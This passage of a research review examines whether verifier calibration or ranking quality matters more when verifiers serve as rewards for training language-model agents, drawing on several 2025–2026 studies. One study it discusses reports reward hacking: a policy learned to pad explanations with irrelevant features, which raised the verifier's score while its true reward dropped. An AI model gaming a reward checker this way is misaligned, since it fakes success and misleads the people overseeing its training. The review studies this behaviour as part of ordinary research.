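The best-known claim that calibration matters for training comes from *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025). Its verifiers read everything a coding agent did to fix a reported bug and estimate the probability that the fix works. Verifiers A and B were almost equally useful for picking the best of several attempts, raising the agent's success rate by 4.7% and 4.5%, but A's expected calibration error (ECE) was about a third of B's. When used as the reward for training the agent, A produced steady improvement, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

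These results are consistent because selection and training use a verifier differently. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that selection depends only on the highest score, whereas training averages over the whole group. B could pick good attempts and still score many of the others inaccurately.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. A's AUROC was 0.095 higher than B's, so B also ranked attempts worse overall. Their training sets also differed. Both had 20,000 examples, but A's came from several sources and agents, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from a single source, with one success for every four failures.

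That ratio could explain much of the difference in ECE. An attempt that looks equally typical of successes and failures should score 0.67 after training on A's ratio and 0.20 after training on B's. Shum and colleagues measured calibration on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which fixes 67% of the bugs, so A's ratio happened to match the test. Their training method, GSPO, subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, so it would cancel much of the error from a wrong ratio but not the error from worse ranking.

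Shum and colleagues could have run a cleaner test with the verifiers from another experiment, in which they varied the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the amount of data fixed. Going from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures raised the ECE on Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts from 0.121 to 0.541, but lowered the AUROC only from 0.755 to 0.738. Using those verifiers as rewards would have come much closer to separating calibration from the ability to rank attempts. An even better test would distort verifier A's scores with a function that preserves their order.

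They also trained an agent with a reward model they call poorly calibrated, and it did much worse. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, for example, it solved 21% of the problems, compared with 33% for an agent trained with their final verifier, SWE-RM. But this reward model, which was separate from A and B, had been trained on 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM, and it also had a lower AUROC.

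Shum and colleagues support their view with a derivation, arguing that if a reward is calibrated, the average update equals the one that true correctness would give. The argument also requires that, among attempts with the same score, correctness is unrelated to the direction in which each attempt would push the policy. Without this condition, the result can fail. For example, a verifier that gives every attempt the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but every advantage is 0, so the policy learns nothing.

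Adding SWE-RM's score to the unit test results in the training reward raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs, from 51.8% to 54.8%. SWE-RM has both good ranking and good calibration, so we can't attribute the gain to either one alone.

### When scores are wrong but the ranking is right

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the level of the scores from their order. To explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, the policy, a four-billion-parameter model, named the features that decided the outcome. A program can compute those features exactly, so the researchers knew the true reward of every explanation while training the policy on a deliberately flawed reward. The true reward started at 0.731, and the table shows its value after 150 steps. Paired figures come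 from two random seeds.

| Reward used in training | True reward at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |

The verifier with a missing rule gave rewards that were 0.31 and 0.38 too low in its two runs, which is a large calibration error. It still mostly ranked explanations correctly, and the policies trained with it did about as well as those trained on the exact reward. The language model judge's scores were too high at the start, 0.88 when the true value was 0.73, but training against it did no measurable harm either.

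The verifier in the last row overestimated rewards because it failed to detect irrelevant features. The policy learned to exploit this by naming more of them, going from about six per explanation to between seven and nine. On new examples, the verifier gave the first of the two policies trained against it a reward of 0.94, while that policy's true reward fell to 0.667.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3) as verifiers that scored too low with the same amount of ranking error. When they repeated the experiments with different software and models, overestimates were again worse, but the amount of damage varied and they couldn't explain why. The task is narrow and its rewards aren't probabilities of a correct answer, but the results agree with the arithmetic of GRPO, which implies that errors in the level of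 scores harm training much less than errors in their ranking.

Checks on a fixed set of answers can fail to show which verifier will train the best policy. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compared language models as verifiers for medical, legal and financial questions, measuring quality by agreement with stronger judges. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with those judges about equally often. But training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B left the policy worse than the untrained model. Very low agreement was a useful warning sign, but among the better verifiers, agreement didn't reliably identify the best one for training.
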